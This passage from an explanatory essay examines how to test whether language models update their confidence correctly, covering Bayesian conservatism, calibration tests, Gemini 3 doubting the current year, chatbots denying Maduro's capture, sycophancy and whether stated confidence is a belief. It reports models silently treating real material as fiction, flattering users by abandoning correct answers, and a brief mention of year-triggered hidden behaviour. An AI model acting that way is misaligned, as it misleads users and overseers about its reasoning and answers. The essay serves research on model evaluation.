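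Du Charme reasoned that if people avoid extreme numbers, the same piece of evidence should move them less when they are already far from even odds. He showed 26 students a series of heights and asked for the odds that they came from men or from women. The students' answers were close to Bayes' rule as long as the correct odds stayed within 10 to 1 either way, and too cautious beyond that. The likelihood ratio implied by their answers was 1.47 times larger when they saw a height at moderate odds than when they saw the same height at extreme odds. A single height that strongly favored one sex also moved them too little, although they had hardly any evidence to combine. A second experiment, on the lengths of invented species of fish, showed the same pattern.

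When Du Charme set the starting odds at 100 to 1, the students updated almost correctly up to nearly 1,000 to 1, which doesn't fit a fixed dislike of big numbers. He tentatively concluded that people resist moving far from whatever odds the experimenter gives them.

Benjamin argues that reporting habits can't explain all of human conservatism. If people only distorted the scale, any two problems with the same correct answer would get the same response. In an experiment by Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky, one outcome led the other by three in samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17, so the correct answer was the same for all four. People still gave less extreme answers for the larger samples.

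Du Charme's comparison works for a scale that bends at the extremes. It would not distinguish D from C, because D's scale is compressed by the same factor everywhere. Both D's and C's reported log-odds move half as far as they should from any starting point. Benjamin notes that uniform compression produces the same measured under-updating as a real failure to use the evidence.

A tester can tell C from D by changing the source of the evidence. If the tester replaces the archive paragraph with evidence that C fully trusts and that also has a likelihood ratio of 9, C now moves from a reported 3.6% to 25%, while D still moves from 3.6% to 10%.

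The tester can also supply the prior. If the prompt tells both models that the claim has a probability of 3.6%, and both accept this, C goes to 10% as before. D starts from 3.6% internally, updates to 25% and reports 37%, which has half the log-odds of 25%. In the regression, D's a and b are now both 0.5. However, a model that gave half weight to the supplied prior and half weight to the paragraph would also answer 37%, so that answer rules out C but doesn't prove that the model is D.

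*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept each patient's current record fixed and told the model that the earlier estimate of risk had been 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. For patients who might need mechanical ventilation, they did this at 4,580 points in time and collected 22,900 responses. Apart from random variation in the model's output, any difference between the five answers for one record must come from the supplied prior.

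### What a calibration test adds

Du Charme advised researchers to measure how people use the response scale in every experiment on updating. A calibration test measures this for a language model.

Suppose each of the four chatbots judges many claims like the one about the bridge, always with evidence whose likelihood ratio is 9. A and C start out calibrated. The claims that B puts at 1.2% are true 10% of the time. D's internal confidence is calibrated, but its reports are not.

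| Model | Reported before | True, before the evidence | Reported after | True, given the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 1.2% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 3.6% | 3.6% | 10% | 25% |
| D | 3.6% | 0.14% | 10% | 1.2% |

A calibration test that uses only the answers given after the evidence shows the same 40-point error in A and B. The updating test distinguishes A from B but gives identical results for C and D. The calibration test distinguishes C from D, because C's claims are true more often than it reports and D's are true much less often. The calibration test also shows whether B has a fault at all, since B's final 10% would be correct if the claims it puts at 1.2% were true 1.2% of the time.

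The calibration test needs many claims when the probabilities are this low. Among 100 claims reported at 3.6%, a tester would expect three or four true ones for C and probably none for D, and chance variation could easily hide that difference.

The two kinds of test can also seem to contradict each other. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev and colleagues, 1994) examines the role of random error in judgments, given that people look underconfident in updating experiments and overconfident in calibration studies. Suppose someone should be 99% confident in each of several claims but reports 89% or 100% with equal chance. The average report is 94.5%, which looks underconfident. A calibration study groups claims by the reported number, and those reported at 100% are true only 99% of the time, which looks overconfident. A tester who combines the two kinds of result therefore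 has to know how much a model's answers vary when nothing has changed.

### Designing the test

Each question should go to the model in a fresh conversation. If the model answers before and after the evidence in the same conversation, its first number is part of the input for the second, and it may repeat that number. How the evidence is split up can matter too. In one experiment that Benjamin reviews, people who saw three signals for one answer and two for the other reached slightly different beliefs depending on whether the five came together or in two batches.

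The test should include evidence both for and against the claim. C's reported log-odds rose by 1 after evidence of weight 2. That fits b = 0.5 with no lean, but it also fits a model with b = 0 and c = 1, which ignores the content of the evidence and raises its number whenever it sees new text. After equally strong evidence against the claim, C's log-odds would fall by 1 and the other model's would rise by 1.

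The evidence also needs to vary in strength. Kahneman and Tversky told people about two decks of cards, one with two thirds of its cards marked "a" and the other with one third, and asked which deck a sample had come from. Benjamin reports the median answers.

| Cards marked "a" and "b" | Correct answer | Median answer | Evidence sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 and 4 | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
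| 40 and 20 | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

A test with only the smallest sample would have found moderate under-updating. Testing all three showed that the median person paid almost no attention to the number of cards. People can also over-update when evidence is very weak. Chan and colleagues cite research in which people over-updated on signals that were right less than 60% of the time and under-updated on more reliable ones.

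Their own experiment follows most of these rules. Participants see a grid of 100 black and white squares and estimate the chance that a randomly chosen square is white. They then receive a test result that is right 60% or 80% of the time, and for nearly every grid they update on both a positive and a negative result. The grid appears for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. When they had longer to look, participants gave more weight to their prior and less to the test result, although Bayes' rule gives no reason for this. The coefficients are therefore not fixed traits of a person, and a tester shouldn't assume they are fixed for a model.

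Researchers need a control with no information to measure how much a model's confidence moves for no reason. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on people, includes clues that favour neither answer and gives them their own terms in the regression. When these clues came as part of a story, the regression showed no sign that they strengthened beliefs people already held. People in this experiment overreacted to the real evidence, so conservatism is not universal. For language models, Li and colleagues include a condition with three related but unhelpful paragraphs, which can be compared with the question alone.

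Stability under such controls isn't enough, because a model that always gives the same number would pass all of them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes this point and pairs rewordings that shouldn't change the answer with real changes in the evidence that should.

Finally, the tester should keep the format of the question the same before and after the evidence. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), naming the answer options in the prompt lowered stated confidence by about 3.2 points. Such a drop hardly matters near 50%, but a fall from 97% to 93.8% cuts the odds in half, and a tester who added the options only to the second prompt would mistake it for a response to the evidence. For multiple-choice questions, the tester should also rotate the options and average the log-odds across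 the orders, so that a preference for whichever option comes first cancels out. The tester should shuffle the evidence too. Benjamin reports that the earliest and latest signals influence people more than those in the middle.

### Rounding, noise and evidence of unknown strength

The log-odds scale stretches near 0% and 100%, which matters because models often answer there. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats several psychology experiments with language models. In one experiment, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite, which happens when a model gives the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. A linear regression can't use an infinite number, and any replacement is arbitrary. If a model goes from 0% to 10% after the archive paragraph, replacing the 0% with 1% gives a sensitivity of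 1.09, close to perfect. Replacing it with 0.1% gives 2.14, a large over-update.

Ordinary rounding has a milder version of the same effect. A written 99% could stand for anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, or odds from about 66 to 1 up to 199 to 1, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of nearly 3 could leave the written number unchanged. Igoe and colleagues found that models stating a probability in text used fewer than 100 different values across 13,056 answers. A version they trained to give its probability through a separate numerical output had 18 to 50 times finer resolution. Testers who have only the written numbers can choose claims the model rates closer to 50%, or ask for odds or decimals.

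Noise in the measured prior biases the regression even when the model updates perfectly. Suppose a model's prior log-odds vary across claims with a variance of 3, and random error in its reports adds a variance of 1. The estimate of a will be near 0.75 instead of the correct value of 1, and the model will seem to neglect its priors. Benjamin describes a remedy from economics called an instrumental variable, which affects the prior but is unrelated to the error in measuring it. In an experiment on how people update their beliefs about their quiz performance, researchers used the quiz's difficulty as the instrument, and the corrected estimates were similar to the uncorrected ones. With a language model, it is easier to ask for the prior many times in separate conversations and average the answers.

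The most serious limit is still that the tester may not know how strong the evidence is. The tester can instead ask the model how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, then check whether its update fits those answers. Benjamin describes a 1968 study that did this with 24 students. Their updates were too small given the true probabilities, but closely fitted Bayes' rule when the researchers used the students' own estimates of how likely each sample was. This test can show that a model is consistent, but not that it judges the evidence correctly.

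Models also do badly when asked directly how strong the evidence is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that asking a model for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio gave inflated weights that often had the wrong sign. The researchers had more success asking the model how typical the evidence would be under each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 10, and calculating the ratio themselves. They added 0.5 to each score to avoid dividing by zero, so the ratio cannot exceed 21, however strong the evidence is.

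Without a track record of real outcomes, which a later section covers, the likelihood ratio of 9 for the archive paragraph is only the tester's opinion. Model C updates as if the ratio were 3, which may be correct if the archive is less reliable than the tester thinks.

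## The view that refusing to update can be reasonable

A model that discounts evidence may have good reason to doubt the source. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Google's Gemini 3 and could not convince it that the year was 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* (2025) reprints his account. Karpathy kept showing the model articles and images from what it took to be the future, and it accused him of faking them all with generative AI. It listed "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries and pointed to tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs that they were AI-generated.

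Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once it was on, Gemini 3 searched the web and changed its answer to agree with him. He thought he might have been using an earlier version with an out-of-date system prompt (the instructions a developer puts before the conversation).

The conversation before the search looks like a clear case of ignored evidence. But a defender of the model can compare it to model C from the previous section, which gave the archive paragraph less weight because it treated the archive as only partly reliable.

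### How much a user's evidence can prove

A language model usually can't check who made the text and images in a conversation. Users write fiction, play jokes and run tests, and some have worse motives. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that adversaries can trigger hidden behaviour in a model by manipulating the year.

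Let f be the probability that evidence like this would appear in the conversation if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is the probability that it would appear if the claim were true, divided by f. That probability is at most 1, so the ratio can't be greater than 1/f.

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the year being 2025, and f is 5%. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1/f, or 20, so the evidence can raise the odds from 1:999 to at most 20:999, a probability of about 2%. The output "this is almost certainly fake" would still be consistent with Bayes' rule.

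The next table gives the highest probability that the claim can reach for different priors and values of f.

| Prior | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 10% | 69.0% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

Evidence that is harder to fake has a lower f. As image generators improve, f rises for screenshots and photographs, so a photograph that would have settled a question ten years ago is now weaker evidence.

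### Why ten screenshots are not ten pieces of evidence

Karpathy showed Gemini 3 many items of evidence. If each of ten screenshots had an independent 5% chance of appearing when the claim was false, their combined likelihood ratio could reach 20^10, or about ten trillion, which would outweigh any reasonable prior.

But all ten came from one person, and someone who forges one screenshot will probably forge more. If a forger always produces all ten, the chance of seeing ten when the claim is false is still 5%, and the ratio still can't exceed 20. Suppose instead that after each forged screenshot, the forger has a 90% chance of making another. The chance of seeing ten is then 0.05 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.9%. The ratio can reach 52, and a prior of 1 in 1,000 can rise to 4.9%. The nine extra screenshots add some evidence, but far less than nine independent ones would.

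Newsrooms have a similar rule. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a paper on how duplicated news misleads language models, notes that the two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that three AI agents relying on the same tool or documents may provide much less information than their three separate messages suggest.

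Models often make the opposite mistake and give repetition too much weight. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) examines which sources models side with when two documents conflict. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), it found that models prefer institutions to individuals and social media, but that the preference reverses when a claim from a less credible source appears several times. A model that gives little weight to a tenth screenshot from the same user handles repetition better than models that show this reversal.

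### What year a model should expect

The argument so far supports Gemini 3's update but assumes its prior was reasonable. Critics can reply that a prior of 1 in 1,000 was itself the mistake. Developers release a model months after its training data end, and people may use it for a year or more after that. A model whose training data end in December 2024 and that is released in November 2025 can have no conversations with users in 2024. If it gives 2024 a probability of 99.9% in every conversation, it is wrong every time, which is about as badly calibrated as a model can be. If it instead started with 90% on 2025, the same distrusted screenshots could raise that to 99.4%.

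Gemini 3 was sometimes also told the date directly. Mowshowitz quotes Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI and asked the model to edit it. The system prompt gave the date as November 18, 2025. In its reasoning, the model contrasted this with "real-world (2023-2024) papers" and decided to treat the newsletter as fiction. It returned the edits without mentioning any of this.

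Blair suspects that Google trained the model on so many evaluations that it came to expect one everywhere. On a casual coding task, it gave her a probability between 10% and 65% that it was being evaluated. That expectation could be well calibrated during training, when most conversations are exercises of some kind, and badly calibrated after release.

Van Adrichem and colleagues provide more direct evidence on the prior. They measured which year small open models treat as the current one, both by asking the models and by checking whether a past-tense verb was more probable than a present or future one as the next word after a phrase such as "In 2021 there". In fine-tuned models, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. Fine-tuning also made the models much more confident in the year they stated. Two OLMo 2 models gave their answer a token probability of about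 4% to 6% before fine-tuning, and 60% and 52.5% after.

Giving a different year in the system prompt changed the stated year in 94.6% of 351 trials, each with its own target year, but changed the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%. A model can therefore state a new date when asked and still use verb tenses as if the old date were correct.

A test of this part of a model's calibration has to cover different dates, or many facts that change over time, such as who holds an office. If a tester asks for the year a thousand times on one afternoon, all thousand answers are right or wrong together.

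### What the search changed

A model that ignored all evidence about the date would have ignored the search results too, so Gemini 3's change of mind suggests that it had distrusted the source of the earlier evidence. Users can't easily forge the output of a search tool, so f is much lower for search results. If f is 0.01%, the likelihood ratio can reach 10,000, which can raise the probability from the same prior of 1 in 1,000 to 91%. A single overconfident prior, updated correctly with Bayes' rule, can explain both the refusal and the change of mind.

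However, this is one conversation, and turning on search may have changed more than the source. The model probably received different pages, and a search tool can come with its own instructions. Other users found that Gemini also expressed doubt about search results. Mowshowitz mentions one who saw it question the date in a substantial fraction of coding sessions, sometimes even after a web search.

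*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's post with examples from February 2026, reports that Gemini 3's answers were nearly always reasonable, even when it treated the evidence as unreal in its reasoning. When asked who led the US Department of War, it correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but in its reasoning it had described the news reports it found as "alternate reality or satire". On another question, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated and planned to answer as if they were real. A tester who read only the answers would record a full update, although the reasoning still treated 2026 as hypothetical.

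### Varying who supplies the evidence

As with models C and D, a tester can detect distrust by changing the source, here by presenting the same articles once as a user's upload and once as search results. Suppose three models all refuse to accept the date from the user. The first ignores evidence. The second thinks f is 5% for users and 0.01% for search. The third thinks f is 0.01% for both, but started with a prior of one in a million. If the evidence is certain to appear when the claim is true, they give these probabilities for 2025:

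| Model | No evidence | From the user | From search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the evidence | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Distrusts the user | 0.1% | 2% | 91% |
| Started far too sure | 0.0001% | 1% | 1% |

Only the second model responds differently to the two sources. The third multiplies its odds by 10,000 both times, but a tester who rounds to whole percentages would see only a change from 0% to 1%.

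Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran this kind of test with multiple-choice questions. They took questions that a model answered correctly, added a claim in favour of a plausible wrong answer, and varied who made it. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. All four adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it was only the user's belief. The models also followed a source more often when its stated past accuracy was higher.

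In one comparison, the model sometimes called a lookup tool that returned the wrong answer, and sometimes the user only reported that the tool had returned it. Most models followed the user's report nearly as often as the tool itself. By the reasoning above, this was too trusting, because a user can make up a report. Gemini 3 was arguably too suspicious in a similar situation.

Shapira and colleagues also compared the models on a second set of questions. For half of them, the model had first answered wrongly and the added claim supported the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 might give all outside claims little weight, or it might have been more confident in its first answers. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that differences in confidence could explain differences between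 models. Adoption rates can't distinguish the two explanations, because a model whose confidence falls from 99% to 60% keeps its answer and is counted as not having updated. Repeating the test while measuring the model's probabilities before and after the claim would distinguish them.

### Asking how likely a forgery is

The tester can also ask the model directly whether the evidence is fabricated, but the wording matters. Suppose f is 5% and genuine evidence is certain to appear if the claim is true. After seeing the screenshots, a model with a prior of 0.1% should give a 98% probability that they are fake, while a model with a prior of 50% should give about 5%. Both models distrust the user equally, so their answers differ only because of their priors.

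It is better to ask the model how often a user would produce such screenshots if the year were still 2024, because the answer is its estimate of f. This allows the same consistency check as in the previous section. If the model's estimate of f is 5%, its prior is 1 in 1,000, and it treats the evidence as certain if the claim is true, its final probability should be near 2%. If that probability stays at 0.1%, the model has ignored evidence that should have raised it, given the model's own estimates.

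Models don't always act on what they can say about a source. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three 27-billion-parameter Qwen models identified the source with the better track record about 99% to 100% of the time, but swapping the two sources' records changed their answers by at most 4 percentage points. For one model, the effect was just as small (0.68 points) in the cases where it had correctly identified the reliable source both times it was asked. So even when a model gives a sensible answer about f, the tester still has to measure the update.

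The test should also send the evidence through a real search tool, because a label typed into the prompt would test whether the model accepts the label. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a message's claimed origin changes how much weight models give it, even when nothing in the conversation confirms that origin.

### Where Gemini's doubt about the date came from

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, an informal June 2026 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, traces models' doubt about the current date to a stage of training. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The team gave models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, then measured the share of responses in which the model doubted, in its reasoning or its answer, that it was really 2026.

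They trained a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts from the data for Olmo 3, an open model. The trained model doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the example responses, but not when the examples were Olmo's original ones, which two other companies' models had written.

In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two example responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for only those prompts produced the doubt, and replacing only those responses with Olmo's removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts from the Gemini version had almost no effect. The team interprets this to mean that the doubt comes most strongly from the date examples but also fits the rest of Gemini's responses, so it appears even without those examples.

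This weakens the defence of the model, because Gemini 3 Flash had the same knowledge and the same cutoff date in every run. If its doubt were simply what Bayes' rule implies for a model with old training data, the doubt should have appeared regardless of which model wrote the examples.

The result doesn't show which part of the reasoning the examples changed. They could have taught the models a prior favoring an earlier year, a distrust of documents, or a habit of voicing doubts, and the score doesn't distinguish between these. The team could find out by asking each trained model for the probability that it is 2026, first with no document and then with documents from different sources.

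Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can change the prior itself. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model on data with no years in it, and the model gave the year as 2021 with 19% confidence. A control model gave 2023 with 47.5% confidence.

Blair's explanation is too much training on evaluations, which would point to reinforcement learning, a stage that comes after supervised fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* is evidence against this, because Gemini models with only supervised fine-tuning behaved much like the finished products on a range of safety tests. But the model that wrote the fine-tuning examples could have picked up the doubt from earlier reinforcement learning. The doubt is also not unique to Gemini. A reader who commented on Google DeepMind's June post ran a quick test and found it in Google's open Gemma models, but not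 much more than in Qwen.

### Good and bad evidence in an older experiment

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the quality of the evidence itself. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text and recorded the models' confidence and accuracy. Both models are now old, so the results are mainly useful for the design of new tests. These are GPT-4o's on 200 science questions:

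| Text given with the question | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 0.195 |
| Original supporting text | 98.6% | 91.5% | 0.073 |
| Right answer, reached by a guess or a vague memory | 90.2% | 88.0% | 0.040 |
| Supporting text for a different question | 86.1% | 70.0% | 0.171 |
| Supporting text rewritten to be false | 87.5% | 67.5% | 0.200 |

The third row has the best calibration, although confidence hardly changed with the text. GPT-4o was far too confident without any text. The guesses raised its accuracy by 15 points while its confidence fell slightly, and the two numbers happened to match. The model would score well on a calibration test that used only those answers.

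The last two rows show why a test needs irrelevant text as a control. False text lowered confidence by 5 points, but text about a different question lowered it by 6.4 points, so the first drop may have had nothing to do with contrary evidence.

In a second experiment, every text contained the right answer, but some came from an authoritative source and others from an anonymous post. Kim and colleagues also paired texts that differed in detail, recency or experimental support. Stated confidence was significantly higher with the stronger text across these comparisons, but token probability did not rise, so whether the models appear sensitive to reliability depends on the measure used. Accuracy was in some cases lower with the authoritative source than with the anonymous one.

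Kim and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, not in one fixed claim. A model that switched from a wrong answer at 90% confidence to the right one at 90% confidence would therefore seem not to have updated.

### The denials that Maduro had been captured

On January 3, 2026, the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 am Eastern time that day, WIRED asked the free versions of several chatbots why it had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces part of WIRED's report. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that no credible reporting supported the premise and that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025". Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking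 news* that Claude and Gemini answered correctly.

These replies sound like Gemini 3's to Karpathy, but Gemini 3 had been given articles, while ChatGPT may have had only the question. According to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), the training data for that version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the original reply, and it searched the web and answered correctly. They conclude that the chatbot probably failed to start a search the first time. Perplexity's spokesperson told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power on it, which could have made the answer rely on old data.

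If no search ran, the only evidence was the premise of the question, so neither reply can count as ignoring news reports. The premise is some evidence, since people more often ask why something happened when it did happen, but it is weak. In Perplexity's case, the distrust may have come from a filter applied to the question before the model answered it.

The denials were still badly overconfident. If a leader in Maduro's position has a 1% chance of losing power in any month, the probability that he is still in office after the 16 months between September 2024 and January 2026 is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. A model with no newer information could reasonably doubt that the United States had captured him, but it had no grounds to state flatly that he was still in power.

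To tell whether a chatbot ignored evidence in a case like this, an investigator needs a record of whether it searched, what the search returned, and which of those pages reached the model before it answered. Users normally can't see all of this, and CJR notes that AI companies don't disclose how their systems decide when to search. Without the record, an investigator can paste a news report into a new conversation and ask again. This tests how the model responds to a report from a user, but it doesn't show what happened the first time.

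## The view that stated confidence is not a belief

The tests so far treat the number a chatbot writes as a report, perhaps a distorted one, of how probable it takes a claim to be. A sceptic can deny that the number reports anything. In the bridge case, the chatbot may write "95%" because confident-sounding text usually comes with numbers like that, or because it will stand by its answer. If so, a calibration test measures how well a habit of wording matches the facts, and an updating test measures how the wording changes when the prompt gets longer. There would be no point in asking whether the chatbot ignored the archive paragraph or started out too sure, because it would never have been sure of anything. Model D is a less extreme case, because its reports were compressed but still followed an internal probability.

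Keeling and Street give a philosophical version of this doubt in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024). They think language models plausibly have credences (degrees of confidence in claims), although the evidence is inconclusive. But even if models have credences, the experimental methods used to measure them may be unreliable, and most published statements about a model's confidence could be false.

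### Confidence and the readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested what stated confidence predicts. Each of eight models first answered a question and, in a separate step, rated its confidence in the answer. Kumaran told the model only afterwards that it could either commit to the answer, which would go to a fictitious user, or abstain by saying "I don't know". Kumaran calculated two AUROCs from the same ratings, one measuring how well they separated right answers from wrong ones and the other how well they separated answers the model committed to from those it withheld.

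Stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

A difference like this can also arise from honest, calibrated confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 60%, is right at exactly those rates, and commits only to the 90% answers. Its confidence perfectly predicts whether it commits, with an AUROC of 1, but the AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and most of the 60% answers are right.

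Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlaps with token probability and examined the rest. In the four models that don't reason before answering, the rest still predicted whether the model would abstain (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether its answer was correct (0.49, about chance). In one of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier could predict the later decision from the model's internal activations just after it answered, before the prompt had mentioned abstaining. Its AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a classifier that predicted correctness.

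Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly expresses a readiness to commit. However, people also act on their beliefs, including false ones. Someone who is wrongly sure when a bridge opened will repeat the date and bet on it. The part of stated confidence that doesn't track correctness could be a readiness to commit unrelated to truth, or it could come from the model misjudging its answer, which would affect both the rating and the decision. Kumaran also notes that stated confidence still separates right from wrong answers better than chance, and that a subjective estimate needn't match the truth to count as confidence.

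### Updates and bets that do not fit together

If a model's stated confidence levels express beliefs, they should be consistent with each other and with the model's actions. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested both kinds of consistency in seven models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

They first showed each model a random part of a patient's measurements and recorded the token probability that the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and recorded it again. They also asked the model how probable the new measurements were with and without diabetes, and used Bayes' rule to calculate what the second probability should have been. The mean squared difference between the calculated and recorded probabilities was 0.06 for the most consistent model, Llama 3.1 8B, and between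 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. These are typical gaps of about 24 to 50 percentage points.

Some of this may come from the models' answers about the new measurements, since the probability of an exact glucose reading is an odd thing to ask for. But that can't explain why, in six of the seven models, the probability after all the measurements predicted the real diagnosis worse than the probability after only some of them. Pal and colleagues used token probabilities because the models often refused to state a number, so this part of the evidence also counts against token probability as a measure of belief.

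In the second experiment, the models gave probabilities for open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus and then bet on them at the market's odds. A model that gives an event 70% when the market gives it 40% should bet that it will happen. No model bet in the direction of its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against it more than half the time. Yet the bets stayed much the same when Pal and colleagues changed the payoff rule, so something fairly stable was guiding them.

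The models saw the market's odds only when they bet, and could reasonably have treated them as evidence. In the example, doing so would lower the model's probability from 70% towards the market's 40% and make the bet smaller. The bet would reverse only if the model's probability fell below the market's.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for wrong answers instead. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points, and abstaining earned nothing. With confidence c, answering has an expected value of c − (1 − c)λ, so it is worthwhile only if c is at least λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

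The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% when the penalty was 10 or more. Its decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 40% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 67% and 26%.

Stated confidence also hardly changed with the penalty for a wrong answer. A belief should behave this way, since the penalty doesn't affect whether the answer is right. A readiness to commit to an answer should fall as the penalty rises. But the decisions hardly changed either, so the experiment can't show whether stated confidence is a belief or a readiness to commit.

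### Debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates on policy questions among ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each speech, the model that gave it privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average rating was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final ratings were 75% or higher.

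At most one side can win a debate, so the two sides' chances of winning can't add up to more than 100%. If both sides gave themselves a 75% chance in each of 100 debates and both were calibrated, together they would win 150 of the 100 debates. Calibrated ratings therefore can't average more than 50% across both sides, so we can tell without judging the debates that an average of 72.9% is too high.

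A single debate in which both sides say 75% proves less, because each debater may know something the other doesn't. In the opening round, for instance, neither had seen the other's speech. The averages are therefore better evidence than the 61.7% figure.

The increase in confidence during the debates is also a failure of updating. A strong rebuttal should raise one side's chance of winning and lower the other's by the same amount, so the average should stay the same. But when models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%.

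These results could come from a model that believes it is winning or from one that writes what a debater would be expected to write. The prompt described the ratings as bets and suggested thinking of them as dollar amounts, but no choice depended on them. A tester could let each debater choose between a prize for winning the debate and a lottery with a 60% chance of the same prize. A debater that rates its chance of winning at 83% but picks the lottery is not acting on its rating.

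### Giving way without evidence

A sceptic can also point to answers that change for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), cites an earlier experiment in which the question "are you sure?" changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the same question changed 4% to 11% of answers, and false claims by the user changed 15% to 34%. A model that drops a correct answer only because the user objects has learned nothing about the question, but an updating test that counts every change as a response to evidence would give it credit.

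An objection can still be weak evidence, because people object more often to wrong answers. If users object to 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection divides the odds that the answer is right by 4. A model with 95% confidence should then drop to 83% and keep its answer, while one with 70% confidence should drop to 37% and reconsider. If a test includes an objection to every answer, the objections carry no information about which answers are right, but the model doesn't have access to that fact.

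A model that acts on its confidence should therefore give up doubtful answers more readily than confident ones. Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were incorrect and scored this tendency from −1 (the reverse) to +1 (perfectly consistent). GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when the researchers measured confidence by token probability and 0.64 when they measured it by agreement among samples, so whether this model appears to act on its confidence depends on the measure used.

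In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the effect of a user's objection from the effect of any answer supplied with it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave 81 wrong answers that it did not correct when asked once to answer again. Repeating the request up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. Plausible wrong answers from the user also led the model to abandon many right ones, so it was largely following whatever answer the user supplied.

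Tran also compared several measures of confidence on the same conversations. After one message from the user, the ECE of stated confidence fell, the ECE of a score based on the probability of the answer's words rose, and the ECE of the token probability of "True" stayed about the same. Tran argues that measures which respond so differently can't all estimate one underlying confidence. For small models, this is good evidence for the sceptic's view, but it doesn't show which measure, if any, should count as the model's belief.

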